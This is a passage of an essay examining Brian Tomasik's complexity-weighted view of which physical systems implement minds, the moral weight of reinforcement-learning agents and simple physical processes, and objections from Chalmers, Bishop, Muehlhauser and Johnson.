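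A commenter on *Taking Occam Seriously*, a LessWrong post that discusses Almond's argument, observed that the mapping for a PC stays the same however long the PC runs, while the mapping for a wall has to keep growing. The five gas molecules needed five stipulations per moment, so a run of a thousand moments would need five thousand. As the mapping grows, the interpretation's weight soon becomes minute, though it never reaches zero.

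Millhouse's academic philosophy paper *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019) develops a very similar test. Millhouse also ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, but he first requires the physical system to have a counterpart for whatever would be true of the abstract machine under other inputs.

This example uses invented numbers to show what the weights do. A system is in agony under one reading and in bliss under another. A trivial reading is then added.

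| Reading | K | V | Share of weight, first two readings | Share of weight, all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agony | 10 | −100 | 99.9999% | 0.8% |
| Bliss | 30 | +100 | 0.0001% | almost nothing |
| Trivial | 3 | −0.001 | not included | 99.2% |
| **Value of the system** | | | **about −99.9998** | **about −0.78** |

With two readings, the formula behaves as Tomasik would want. The blissful reading needs 20 more bits, so it gets about a millionth of the weight and hardly affects the total. But adding the trivial reading cuts the system's disvalue by a factor of about 129, although nothing about the agony has changed. The weights must add up to 1, so the trivial reading takes weight from the others.

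Interpretations like this are always available. Tomasik's example is an automaton that moves from one state to another on any input. If we call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second, any object implements the automaton. He notes that the formula vastly favours simple computations like this one, and computations that run for only a few steps, because even a contrived mapping is short when it covers few states or steps.

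Trivial readings dilute some minds more than others, so they can change how minds compare. If the agonised reading had needed 20 bits instead of 10, its contribution would have shrunk to about −0.0008, which is less than the trivial reading contributes.

Tomasik considers two responses. Perhaps the value of a trivial computation is too small to matter, or perhaps we should accept that simple computations dominate ethically. The first response doesn't help with dilution, because the trivial reading's weight causes it. Even if that reading had a value of exactly zero, the total would still be about −0.78.

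Dropping the requirement that the weights add up to 1 would help. The agony would then contribute about −0.098 whatever other readings existed, and the trivial reading would add only −0.000125. The two programs on one computer would also count as two. The totals would no longer be averages, but they could still be used to compare systems.

Another remedy is to judge a mapping's simplicity relative to the complexity of the machine it maps the system onto. In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, Millhouse (2018) explains that his criterion discounts simplicity in this way. A short mapping onto a two-state automaton is weak evidence that the system has the automaton's structure, because the automaton itself takes hardly any longer to describe than the mapping. The evidence is much better when a short mapping leads to a complex program. This seems to be what Tomasik needs, although he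 would still have to decide how large the discount should be.

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the language used to write the programs. The usual reply, repeated in Millhouse's 2018 paper, is that changing the language lengthens the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits. That limit is enough to discount interpretations of a wall as a mind, since a mapping that keeps growing will eventually exceed any fixed allowance, but it doesn't settle the choice between mappings of similar length. Suppose a second language makes the blissful mapping 10 bits long and the agonised one 30. The value of the two-reading system is then +99.9998 instead of −99.9998, although the physics is the same.

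*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that simplicity is a property of form while generalisation is a property of function, and that for systems that interact with their surroundings, any correlation between the two depends on interpretation. If so, we can't use simplicity to settle interpretations, even by picking the language in which simple models predict best, without having settled some already. Tomasik is relaxed about this. He lists raw intuition among the possible measures of complexity, and since he doesn't think there is a true weighting, he can treat the choice of language as one more judgment, though the example shows that a lot can depend on it.

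### Reliability and the branches that never run

Tomasik takes two further standards from Chalmers's reply to Putnam's theorem. Chalmers objects that Putnam matched only the states a rock happened to pass through on one occasion. If the rock implements an automaton, it must go from state A to state B reliably, even when its surroundings are slightly different. The rock must also have the structure for transitions that never came up. If the automaton's rules take C to D, some physical state of the rock must count as C, and the rock must be such that it would move to D if it were in that state.

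These conditions still allow many interpretations. Chalmers himself shows that any object containing a clock and a dial satisfies them for every automaton without inputs. The clock runs reliably through a sequence of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. One dial setting can represent the automaton's actual run, and other settings can represent how it would have run from states that never occurred.

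Inputs make it harder to count an arbitrary system as implementing an automaton, but a system with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs still counts as implementing any automaton with the same outward behaviour. Chalmers imagines one machine that always outputs 0, and another that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine had a dial and a record of its inputs, it would also count as testing for primes under this definition.

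Chalmers's solution is what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the rules specify. A fake implementation could succeed only if each region stored the previous states of all the others. With three components, the system would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger. Chalmers concedes that such a system would still technically pass, and thinks the definition needs a further condition, perhaps that one uniform mechanism underlies each transition.

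In *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller retells Godfrey-Smith's less extravagant example of a contrived interpretation, in which a bucket of water works as a vending machine. Each coin dropped into the bucket puts the water in a new state and makes a unique pattern of ripples, and a device at the surface sorts the ripples into "nothing", "a Coke" and "a Coke and change". Schiller would exclude the bucket by requiring that two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without disturbing the system's organisation. In the bucket, a swap would change the ripples, and someone would have to rebuild the sorting device. Tomasik could reach a similar conclusion by appealing to simplicity, since the sorting device needs a long list of ripple patterns.

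The strictest version of Tomasik's formula would give an interpretation zero weight if it failed on any branch of the algorithm. But he shares a worry that Bishop (2002) raised against Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*.

Bishop imagines a robot that looks at a red square and has a vivid experience of red. Its input is fixed in advance, so an engineer can delete every branch of its program that the robot will not take, one at a time, until only an unbranching sequence of states is left. If the missing branches mattered, the robot's experience would have to fade or vanish at some point, even though each deletion removed only code that was never going to run.

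Chalmers objected that the trimmed robot no longer responds to its input and merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replied that a camera fault could make the original robot just as insensitive to what was in front of it, by leaving its image store stuck on a red square. But the robot's program and the numbers it reads would be unchanged, so Bishop thinks its experience would be too.

Tomasik's own version uses a Python program, R, which is conscious by Chalmers's standard when it runs on a particular input X. A programmer who knows X can replace the variables with the values they will take, which gives a program R′. The outcome of every test in R′ is now known, so the programmer can delete the branches that won't run, which gives R″. Where R checked whether a light was too bright and then looked away, R″ just looks away. On input X, the two programs perform roughly the same operations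 apart from the checking, and Tomasik finds it odd to say that R″ is less conscious. (He assumes that the computer doesn't start on several branches and discard the wrong ones, as some processors do.)

He remarks that this makes him glad not to be a Type-B physicalist. Someone who thinks consciousness is a definite thing has to say whether R″ has it, while Tomasik only has to decide how much the unused branches should affect the weight. He still wants them to have some effect. Under one example rule, Santa Claus comes to New York whenever London is windy, and the Earth goes round the Sun whenever London is calm. On a calm day the world conforms to this rule, but it wouldn't have if London had been windy, so Tomasik thinks the calm day should get little weight as an implementation of the rule.

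Bishop's argument is convincing against the strict requirement, but it doesn't establish his conclusion that any open system would share the robot's experience. The trimmed robot and the rock both lack the unused branches, but we can still read the robot's states with the short rule that worked before the trimming, whereas the rock needs a mapping with the whole run written into it. We can therefore distinguish them by the simplicity of the mapping, without considering what would have happened otherwise. This lets Tomasik treat counterfactual robustness as a matter of degree without having to count walls as minds.

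Whether counterfactual properties should matter at all depends partly on whether they are physical. Bishop holds that they aren't, according to the abstract of the talk *Counterfactual Computational Vehicles of Consciousness*, whose speaker rejects his argument. But R differs physically from R″ because it has instructions in memory that R″ lacks, even if they do nothing during the run. It is harder to explain why idle instructions should make a pain worse.

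### Naturalness, behaviour and prediction

Some representations seem to need less interpreting than others. Putting one atom next to another is a fairly direct physical case of 1 + 1 = 2, while a row of binary digits could stand for many things. Tomasik considers giving extra weight to the more direct, natural representations. This might favour brains over computers, because a neuron's firing rate can represent a magnitude directly.

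He then largely argues against his own suggestion, because the complexity of the mapping should already reflect the difference and because natural quantities can be ambiguous too. If a computer's scheduler used little balls instead of binary digits, we could count the balls and still not know whether seven of them meant a priority, a position in a list or a number of seconds. Chalmers raises a different objection: nobody seems to have an objective way of telling natural states from unnatural ones, and we would need one if having a mind is an objective matter. This troubles Tomasik less because he doesn't think having a mind is an objective matter.

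How a system uses its symbols is a better guide to what they mean. Tomasik imagines an agent that learns from rewards. It takes an action three times, receives 0011, 0110 and 0111, and keeps taking it. The next three times, it receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and from then on it avoids the action. As ordinary binary numbers, the rewards are 3, 6 and 7, then 15, 11 and 8, so the agent gives up the action just after its largest rewards. Many computers use a different code, two's complement, in which the leftmost of four digits is worth −8 instead of 8. In that code, the later rewards are −1, −5 and −8, and the agent's behaviour makes sense. The ordinary reading is still possible, but it needs a more complicated explanation.

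This is Tomasik's most persuasive example, since it shows how a seemingly arbitrary choice of code can have a best answer. But its implications for welfare are limited, because in many learning problems, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged. The agent's avoidance shows that the later rewards were worse than its alternatives, but not that they were below zero in any sense that matters morally. To conclude that they were bad, we have to rely on the code or on a further judgment about where zero lies.

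Prediction extends the same idea and is why Tomasik would read thirst in a dog's brain but not in a wall. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, makes a similar point about a robot crossing an obstacle course. Whatever path the robot takes, someone can label its states so that it counts as following an algorithm for that path. But some labellings also predict what the robot will do on new courses, which is a reason to prefer them. Curtis-Trudel compares this with drawing a curve through data points, where a sufficiently complicated curve fits every point but may still miss the next one.

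Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is an informative general rule for choosing labellings. He thinks the choice depends on what researchers want to explain, just as the same pile is 52 if we are counting cards and one if we are counting decks. This works well in science, where researchers have a particular question, but it helps Tomasik less, because he wants to know how much a system matters and has to compare readings that answer different questions.

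### The Bayesian version

Tomasik also tries to get simplicity and prediction out of a single rule. Pretend that some random computation *c*, under an interpretation *i*, generated the physical system *p*. Bayes' theorem then says how plausible each pair is, given the system:

P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) × P(c, i).

The term P(c, i) is how plausible the pair was to begin with, and it can penalise complexity through 2 to the power −K as before. The term P(p | c, i) is the probability of the exact physical details given the pair. A computation rarely determines these details. If any voltage below 0.5 means 0, we can't infer the exact voltage from a bit that is 0, so the interpretation has to include a probability for each voltage.

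The two terms favour different computations, since very simple ones start out more plausible but elaborate ones predict the details better. Tomasik hopes at first that the product of the terms might favour something in between. Then he notices that scientists judge physical theories in the same way, by simplicity and fit to data. If the system runs for long enough, the computation with the highest product may be the laws of physics, with an interpretation that maps everything onto itself.

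An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the true physics takes 1,000 more bits to state than a psychological model of a brain, but predicts each observation with certainty, while the psychological model gives each one a probability of one half. The psychological model starts 2 to the power 1,000 times as probable as the physics. Each observation halves that ratio, so the two are equally probable after 1,000 observations, and physics is more probable from then on.

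Tomasik accepts that physics is a reasonable answer to what the system computes. But a physical description doesn't give functionalists what they wanted, which was to describe the system in simpler, more agent-like terms than the motion of every particle. We could avoid this problem by requiring the model to predict only some things, such as whether a dog walks to its bowl. Someone would then have to choose which things, and that is much the same as choosing the level of description.

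Partly for such reasons, Tomasik thinks it may be better to judge high-level functions directly. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Most of the debate about rocks and walls concerns formal automata, but we have better intuitions about tasks such as detecting a stimulus or learning from a reward. We don't need to work out the algorithm in a rabbit's brain to see that it is escaping from a predator.

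Contrived interpretations are possible at this level too. Suppose "reinforcement" means continuing to do something to an increased degree. A falling ball fits this definition because it falls faster and faster. A ball that hits the ground after five seconds and stays there fits only if we define its activity as "falling before five seconds or lying still afterwards", and the awkward "or" shows that this description is contrived. Favoring simple interpretations rules out the second ball but not the first, though few people would say the first has learned anything. That problem comes from the definition of reinforcement, so no weighting of interpretations can fix it.

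### Copies in coloured rooms

The weights also affect which systems an agent should count as itself. Tomasik imagines that someone uploads a person's brain to software and runs three identical copies, one in a blue room and two in a red room. The copies all receive the same inputs and can't sense the colour of their rooms, but they have to bet on it.

Tomasik prefers to say that "I" refers to the thoughts, which are occurring in all three machines, so the algorithm is in both rooms at once. A copy might instead reason that it has a two-thirds chance of being in a red room. All three copies will make the same decision, and the algorithm should bet on red because two of the three systems will then win.

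But under some contrived mapping, the same thoughts are occurring in the walls. Tomasik doesn't deny this, and says people may identify with such copies if they like. But the copies make no difference to the bet. When the algorithm chooses red, the three computers place that bet because they run the algorithm reliably. The mapping that fitted a wall up to that moment almost certainly fails at the next one, since it never predicted where the molecules would go. Someone could extend the mapping afterwards so that the wall's copy wins, but they could do that whichever colour the algorithm chose.

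An agent that wants its decisions to have effects can therefore ignore its copies in walls, even if it gives them some tiny weight. Tomasik compares this with the advice to act as if you are not a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance from random particles and dissolves almost at once. This argument is about what an agent can control, so it would not show that a wall's suffering doesn't matter, since a being can suffer without being able to act on its choices. On that question, Tomasik has to rely on the low weight.

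## What follows for AI, other software and simple physical processes?

Tomasik's method replaces the question "Is it conscious?" about a robot or a chatbot with three others: which mind-like processes does the system contain, how strongly does it contain them, and how much do we care about each? Programmers and neuroscientists can largely answer the first two. The third is a moral question, so two people who agree about every line of a program's code can answer it differently without either making a factual mistake.

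Tomasik's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) illustrates the change with two tiny programs. The first picks the action "smile" if its "mood" variable contains "happy", and "cry" if it contains "sad". Someone who thinks consciousness is awareness of one's own inner states would have to call this program conscious. Tomasik wouldn't call it appreciably conscious, since checking a variable is one of the most basic things software can do.

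The second program controls a robot that senses light, temperature and its own energy level. The program finds the reading furthest from its usual level of reward, broadcasts it to the robot's other parts, adjusts the robot's behaviour and keeps a log that users can request. This follows the outline of global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Tomasik calls the robot marginally sentient. He thinks a trivial system can pass any single test for sentience, so he would use many tests and care more about systems that pass more of them.

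In Reducing Suffering's *Which computations do I care about*, Tomasik says he cares about a broad class of digital minds, with or without bodies, as long as they run the right algorithms. If he had a robot friend he discussed philosophy and shared fears with, he would consider its experiences roughly as important as his own.

### Reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns from numerical rewards. It starts in some state, takes an action, moves to another state and may receive a reward, and over time it comes to favour actions that bring more reward. Tomasik argues in four steps that such programs already matter a little:

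1. Sentience comes in degrees, which depend on how many operations relevant to wellbeing a mind runs and how complex they are.
2. Artificial reinforcement learning captures important operations of animal brains in simplified form.
3. Those operations are relevant to an agent's wellbeing.
4. So present-day reinforcement-learning agents deserve a very small but nonzero degree of moral consideration.

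The second step has the best evidence. Many of these programs learn from a prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value the agent had predicted for its old state, V(s′) is the value it predicts for the new one, and γ is a discount on future rewards. Suppose the agent expected 5, received 2 and now expects 4 more. With γ at 0.99, δ is 2 + 3.96 − 5, or 0.96. Things went slightly better than predicted, so the agent becomes more inclined to repeat the action. Neuroscientists have found that bursts of dopamine in the midbrain signal the same quantity.

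The third step is weaker, because learning isn't the same as liking. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts food, its dopamine spikes at the cue, while the pleasure comes mainly from eating. Tomasik acknowledges this and suggests that pleasure corresponds to r instead of δ. But then the closest match between programs and brains concerns learning, which few people value for its own sake. He guesses in reply that we wouldn't care as much about liking if it happened without the accompanying processes of learning and choice.

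Tomasik gives the resulting obligations low priority. He supposes that a fruit fly, which has about 100,000 neurons, matters thousands of times more than a program per learning update, though he admits to making up this ratio. A computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, so the agents on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. The world has about 10^19 insects. This estimate is for the agents of 2014, and he expected the issue to become pressing as agents grew more sophisticated and industry ran more of them.

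Tomasik adapts the "Three Rs" of animal experimentation for researchers, who could replace these algorithms with less emotion-like ones, reduce the number of agents, and refine the training, for example by using rewards instead of punishments. One team that trained characters for a shooting game gave each a penalty of 1 for being killed and 0.000002 for being wounded. Tomasik suggests game makers could train such characters in advance so that they no longer learn during play.

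That would reduce the amount of reinforcement learning, but Tomasik doesn't think it would remove all moral concern. Parkinson's disease impairs this kind of learning, and we don't care less about people who have it. By analogy, *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* argues that complex goal-directed programs deserve some concern even if they never learn. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot whose developers trained it by reinforcement learning and then fixed its parameters. It also applies to route planners, database software and even proteins, which fold to minimise energy, though Tomasik thinks the moral weight of such things may be minuscule.

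### Is the agent suffering or having fun?

Even if we agree that an agent matters, we may be unable to tell whether its life is good or bad. For example, a program that balances a pole on a cart might receive a reward of 0 at each step until the pole falls, when it receives −1. Its rewards are never positive, but it is unclear whether that means it suffers constantly.

If the program runs for exactly 100 steps and we add 2 to each reward, every course of action gains 200 points. All the rewards are now positive, and the agent behaves as before. Tomasik finds it absurd that this could turn suffering into happiness.

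Tomasik considers setting the zero point between good and bad experiences where the agent would be indifferent between having an experience and having none. An agent that could end its own run would do so if its rewards were negative and keep going if they were positive. But this makes the zero point depend heavily on whether the agent's lifespan is fixed, and Tomasik would still feel the difference between pain and pleasure if he knew exactly when he would die. He prefers to say that bad experiences are those an agent tries to get out of. That leaves the pole balancer ambiguous, since it could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

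The problem came up again in the 2017 discussion of a critique by Mike Johnson. A researcher suggested measuring how vigorously an agent acts, since one that expects good things elsewhere has a reason to hurry. Tomasik replied that someone who eats ice cream quickly after a breakup may only be making themselves less miserable. He also imagined two agents that stay indoors, one because it is at a party and the other because it is cold inside but colder outside. Positive or negative rewards could produce either agent's behaviour. He suspected that we judge the partygoer happy because of what we know about human life, which doesn't apply to a pole balancer.

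This is a serious gap for someone who wants to reduce suffering, because whether we should want more or fewer of these programs depends on whether their value is positive or negative. Tomasik sees the uncertainty as a reason for caution before running vast numbers of them, perhaps even if they receive only positive rewards.

### Degrees and probabilities

In their 2025 work on indicators of consciousness, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues list properties drawn from scientific theories, such as having a global workspace, and check whether an AI system has them. This resembles Tomasik's approach, but they generally treat consciousness as a fact about which we are uncertain, so they would take a workspace in Tomasik's robot as some evidence that the robot is conscious. Tomasik thinks the workspace is part of what we mean by calling the robot conscious, and that there is no hidden fact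 beyond this for it to be evidence of.

In practice, the two approaches can lead to similar decisions. Tomasik argues that people who think consciousness is all or nothing should still assign some small probability to reinforcement-learning programs being conscious, and this probability can play the same role as degrees of consciousness in his own argument. He notes that the approaches could lead to different decisions later if scientists became confident that such programs feel nothing.

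A degree of sentience and a probability of sentience also describe different risks. A million copies of one program might each be assigned a figure of 1 in 1,000. If the figure is a degree of sentience, with a human at 1, the copies certainly matter as much as 1,000 humans. If it is a probability of full sentience, the copies presumably all have it or all lack it, so there is a 99.9% chance that none are sentient and a 0.1% chance that all million are. The expected totals are equal, but someone who distrusts bets on small probabilities can discount only the second case.

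### Hydrogen atoms

If small degrees of sentience count and can be added up, a huge number of barely sentient things can outweigh a smaller number of much more sentient ones. Tomasik gives an example in Reducing Suffering's *Is there suffering in fundamental physics*. The observable universe contains about 10^80 hydrogen atoms, and the Earth has about 10^10 humans. If each atom has 10^−70 times the sentience of a human, the atoms together count as much as all of humanity, and at any higher figure they count for more.

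Whether they do depends on how fast moral weight falls as systems get simpler. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10^27 atoms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system's weight is proportional to some power of the number of atoms in it:

| Weight proportional to | Weight of one atom (human = 1) | Total for 10^80 atoms, in humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of atoms | about 10^−28 | about 10^52 |
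| Its square | about 2 × 10^−56 | about 2 × 10^24 |
| Its cube | about 3 × 10^−84 | about 0.0003 |

Atoms outweigh humanity by a factor of more than 10^14 if we use the square, but all atoms together matter less than a thousandth as much as one person if we use the cube. Tomasik's method doesn't specify which power to use, and intuitions about people and insects can hardly settle a choice at this scale.

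Tomasik thinks simple physical processes will morally outweigh intelligent life in the long run, even if atoms count for less today. He allows intelligent life a generous 10^200 years and compares this with the estimated wait for a new big bang, about 10^(10^(10^56)) years, during which fluctuations in empty space would keep producing short-lived particles. If these particles had almost any moral weight above zero, their total would dominate. He also lists reasons for doubt. Sean Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2014 that such fluctuations don't occur in space that has settled down completely, and if we live in a simulation, most of the physics we seem to see may not exist.

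Tomasik offers the repulsion between two electrons as a possible hint of suffering in physics, since it is a very crude case of detecting something and avoiding it. He isn't sure that attraction is any better, because any net force might count as dissatisfaction with the present state. He expects most people to find happiness in physics about as often as suffering. Someone persuaded that atoms matter might therefore try to create more of them, which is one reason he doubts that people focused on suffering should promote the idea that atoms matter.

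Tomasik has mixed feelings about the conclusion. He says he has come to embrace it, and that he feels a little sympathy for a water droplet, which also takes in influences from its surroundings and responds. But according to Open Philanthropy's record of his 2016 conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, he found it unappealing for physics to dominate his moral concerns, and would to some extent like to limit them to animals such as complex vertebrates.

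Tomasik's compromise resembles a parliament in which each moral outlook controls some of the resources. One split he finds plausible gives 10% to higher animals, 25% to insects and similar creatures, 40% to future digital minds and 25% to the most speculative questions, including physics. When a policy would help one cause and hurt another, he imagines the factions bargaining. This prevents all the resources from going to atoms, but only because he sets the shares by judgment. Using only the sum over interpretations would give priority to whichever systems had the largest total.

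Tomasik has a better argument against letting a small chance that atoms matter settle the issue. Suppose I am split evenly between a view on which an atom has 10^−60 of a human's weight and one on which it has none. If I fix the value of a human at 1, the atoms together have an expected value of 5 × 10^19 humans and dominate. If I fix the value of an atom at 1, a human is worth 10^60 on the first view and infinitely much on the second, so humans dominate. Since he regards panpsychism as a moral attitude, he thinks no fact determines which unit to use. The argument doesn't help someone who has already settled on a weight above 10^−70 for each atom.

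Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, grants that we can't rule out suffering in bacteria or fundamental physics and that common sense is a poor guide here, but he thinks we have reason to doubt it. For example, some people are born without the ability to feel pain. Their brains contain the same kinds of particles as anyone else's and process a great deal of information, so the particles and processing can't be enough to make a person feel pain. Tomasik could reply that parts of a brain may be "conscious to themselves" without the whole person noticing, as he suggests in his paper on reinforcement learning. This would answer the counterexample, but it would also mean that no human report could count against suffering in small things.

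### Where Muehlhauser draws the line

Muehlhauser's example of the sea slugs and the brutalist architecture assumes a threshold for consciousness. He thinks a system must have certain features interacting in the right way to be conscious at all, and he assigns zero to any system below that threshold.

To show why tiny degrees of fit could still matter, Tomasik imagined a machine built to make as many tables as possible. It might have to choose between one table and an enormous number of electrons. If each electron is a table to even a tiny degree, the electrons could add up to more than one table.

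But a machine that scores electrons at zero takes the table. Tomasik's argument from gradual evolution doesn't rule out a score of zero either. He argues, plausibly, that no unconscious parents ever had a fully conscious child, but eyesight also evolved gradually, and stones have no eyesight at all.

Figures from the conversation also show how much the choice matters. Tomasik said an electron might fit the concept "conscious" to a degree of about 0.01%. He was illustrating fit, not estimating moral weight, but if we used that number as a weight, the universe's electrons would matter as much as 10^76 humans. He accepted that he and Muehlhauser might agree in practice if his concern fell steeply enough as systems became simpler and he rounded the smallest values down to zero.

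They would still differ over how to examine a program. Tomasik suggested comparing its length or number of steps with those of a brain-like AI, as a very rough guide. Muehlhauser wanted to know what the steps do, and he would not care about a giant lookup table that imitated a person, however much computation it used. Neither knew of an experiment that could settle such a dispute. They thought it might be slight evidence if their intuitions moved in the same direction after both had learned many more facts.

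### Johnson's bag of popcorn

The broadest criticism of this view came from Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that looks for a mathematical theory of experience. In *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, Johnson (2017) asks the reader to imagine shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some contrived mapping, the moving kernels simulate a person being tortured, though under other mappings they don't. Johnson says that a computationalist must conclude that you both did and did not torture someone. He quotes Tomasik's statement that computations are relative to an observer and infers that nobody could find out which systems suffer.

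Tomasik's weighting largely answers the example because it gives the torture almost no weight, just as it would for torture in a wall. In the discussion, Jessica Taylor proposed a different test, under which a system contains a computation only if the system would have behaved differently had the computation come out differently. Popcorn fails this test unless someone is allowed to invent a new mapping after each change. Another commenter, apparently Tomasik, conceded that any rule for excluding popcorn makes the theory more arbitrary, but added that this may be minor compared with the arbitrariness already involved in deciding what to value.

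The objection is stronger when the competing interpretations are all reasonable. The pole balancer is an ordinary program, the zero point of its reward scale is arbitrary, and simplicity doesn't settle whether it is suffering. Johnson also uses a hard case from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which someone runs an encrypted brain simulation and hides the only key in another galaxy. To anyone without the key, the computer seems to be shuffling random symbols. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a short program that tries every key could count as a simple interpretation, and the simulation would keep much of its weight. A measure that penalized running time would remove nearly all of that weight. Tomasik's standards don't determine which measure to use, although a person's whole experience may depend on the choice.

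Johnson also complains that people who accept this view can't resolve their disagreements. Tomasik thinks animals suffer a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also understands minds as computations, is confident that they don't, because they lack higher-order reasoning. When asked what makes one definition of consciousness better than another, Tomasik appealed to coherence and to his comparison with justice. Johnson answered that opinions can converge only if there is an objective truth for them to converge on.

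That goes too far, because opponents of slavery won most people over to the view that it is unjust without discovering a physical property of injustice. They could appeal to sympathies and principles that their audience already had. But we share far fewer intuitions about web browsers than about people, so the comparison with justice is least helpful for AI, even though that is the case we most need help with. This objection still holds, though a realist has a similar difficulty until someone finds a test. Johnson's own theory holds that the pleasantness of an experience is the symmetry of a mathematical object that represents it. Researchers could compare the theory's predictions with human reports, but they would still have to take its predictions about a beetle on trust.

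He also warns that combining three ideas could justify anything: that suffering is what is bad, that removing it from the universe is critically important, and that each of us must define it for ourselves. This was overstated as a charge against the institute. One of its researchers replied that he hadn't been persuaded by Tomasik's metaphysics and that none of his three current papers relied on it. Tomasik said that his own focus on suffering came from a visceral sense of how bad extreme suffering is, and that he would keep it even if felt qualities were real.

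His reply explains his motives but doesn't remove the danger. In the essay on physics, Tomasik considers whether a civilisation near its end might deliberately trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy everything in its path, if this turned out to reduce particles' suffering. He adds that it should not harm distant aliens, says he isn't proposing it as the solution, and advises against policies that depend on particular assumptions about sentience. A realist who believed that particles suffer could be tempted by the same plan. But evidence might prove the realist wrong, whereas someone who has chosen to count particles as capable of suffering can only be persuaded to choose differently.
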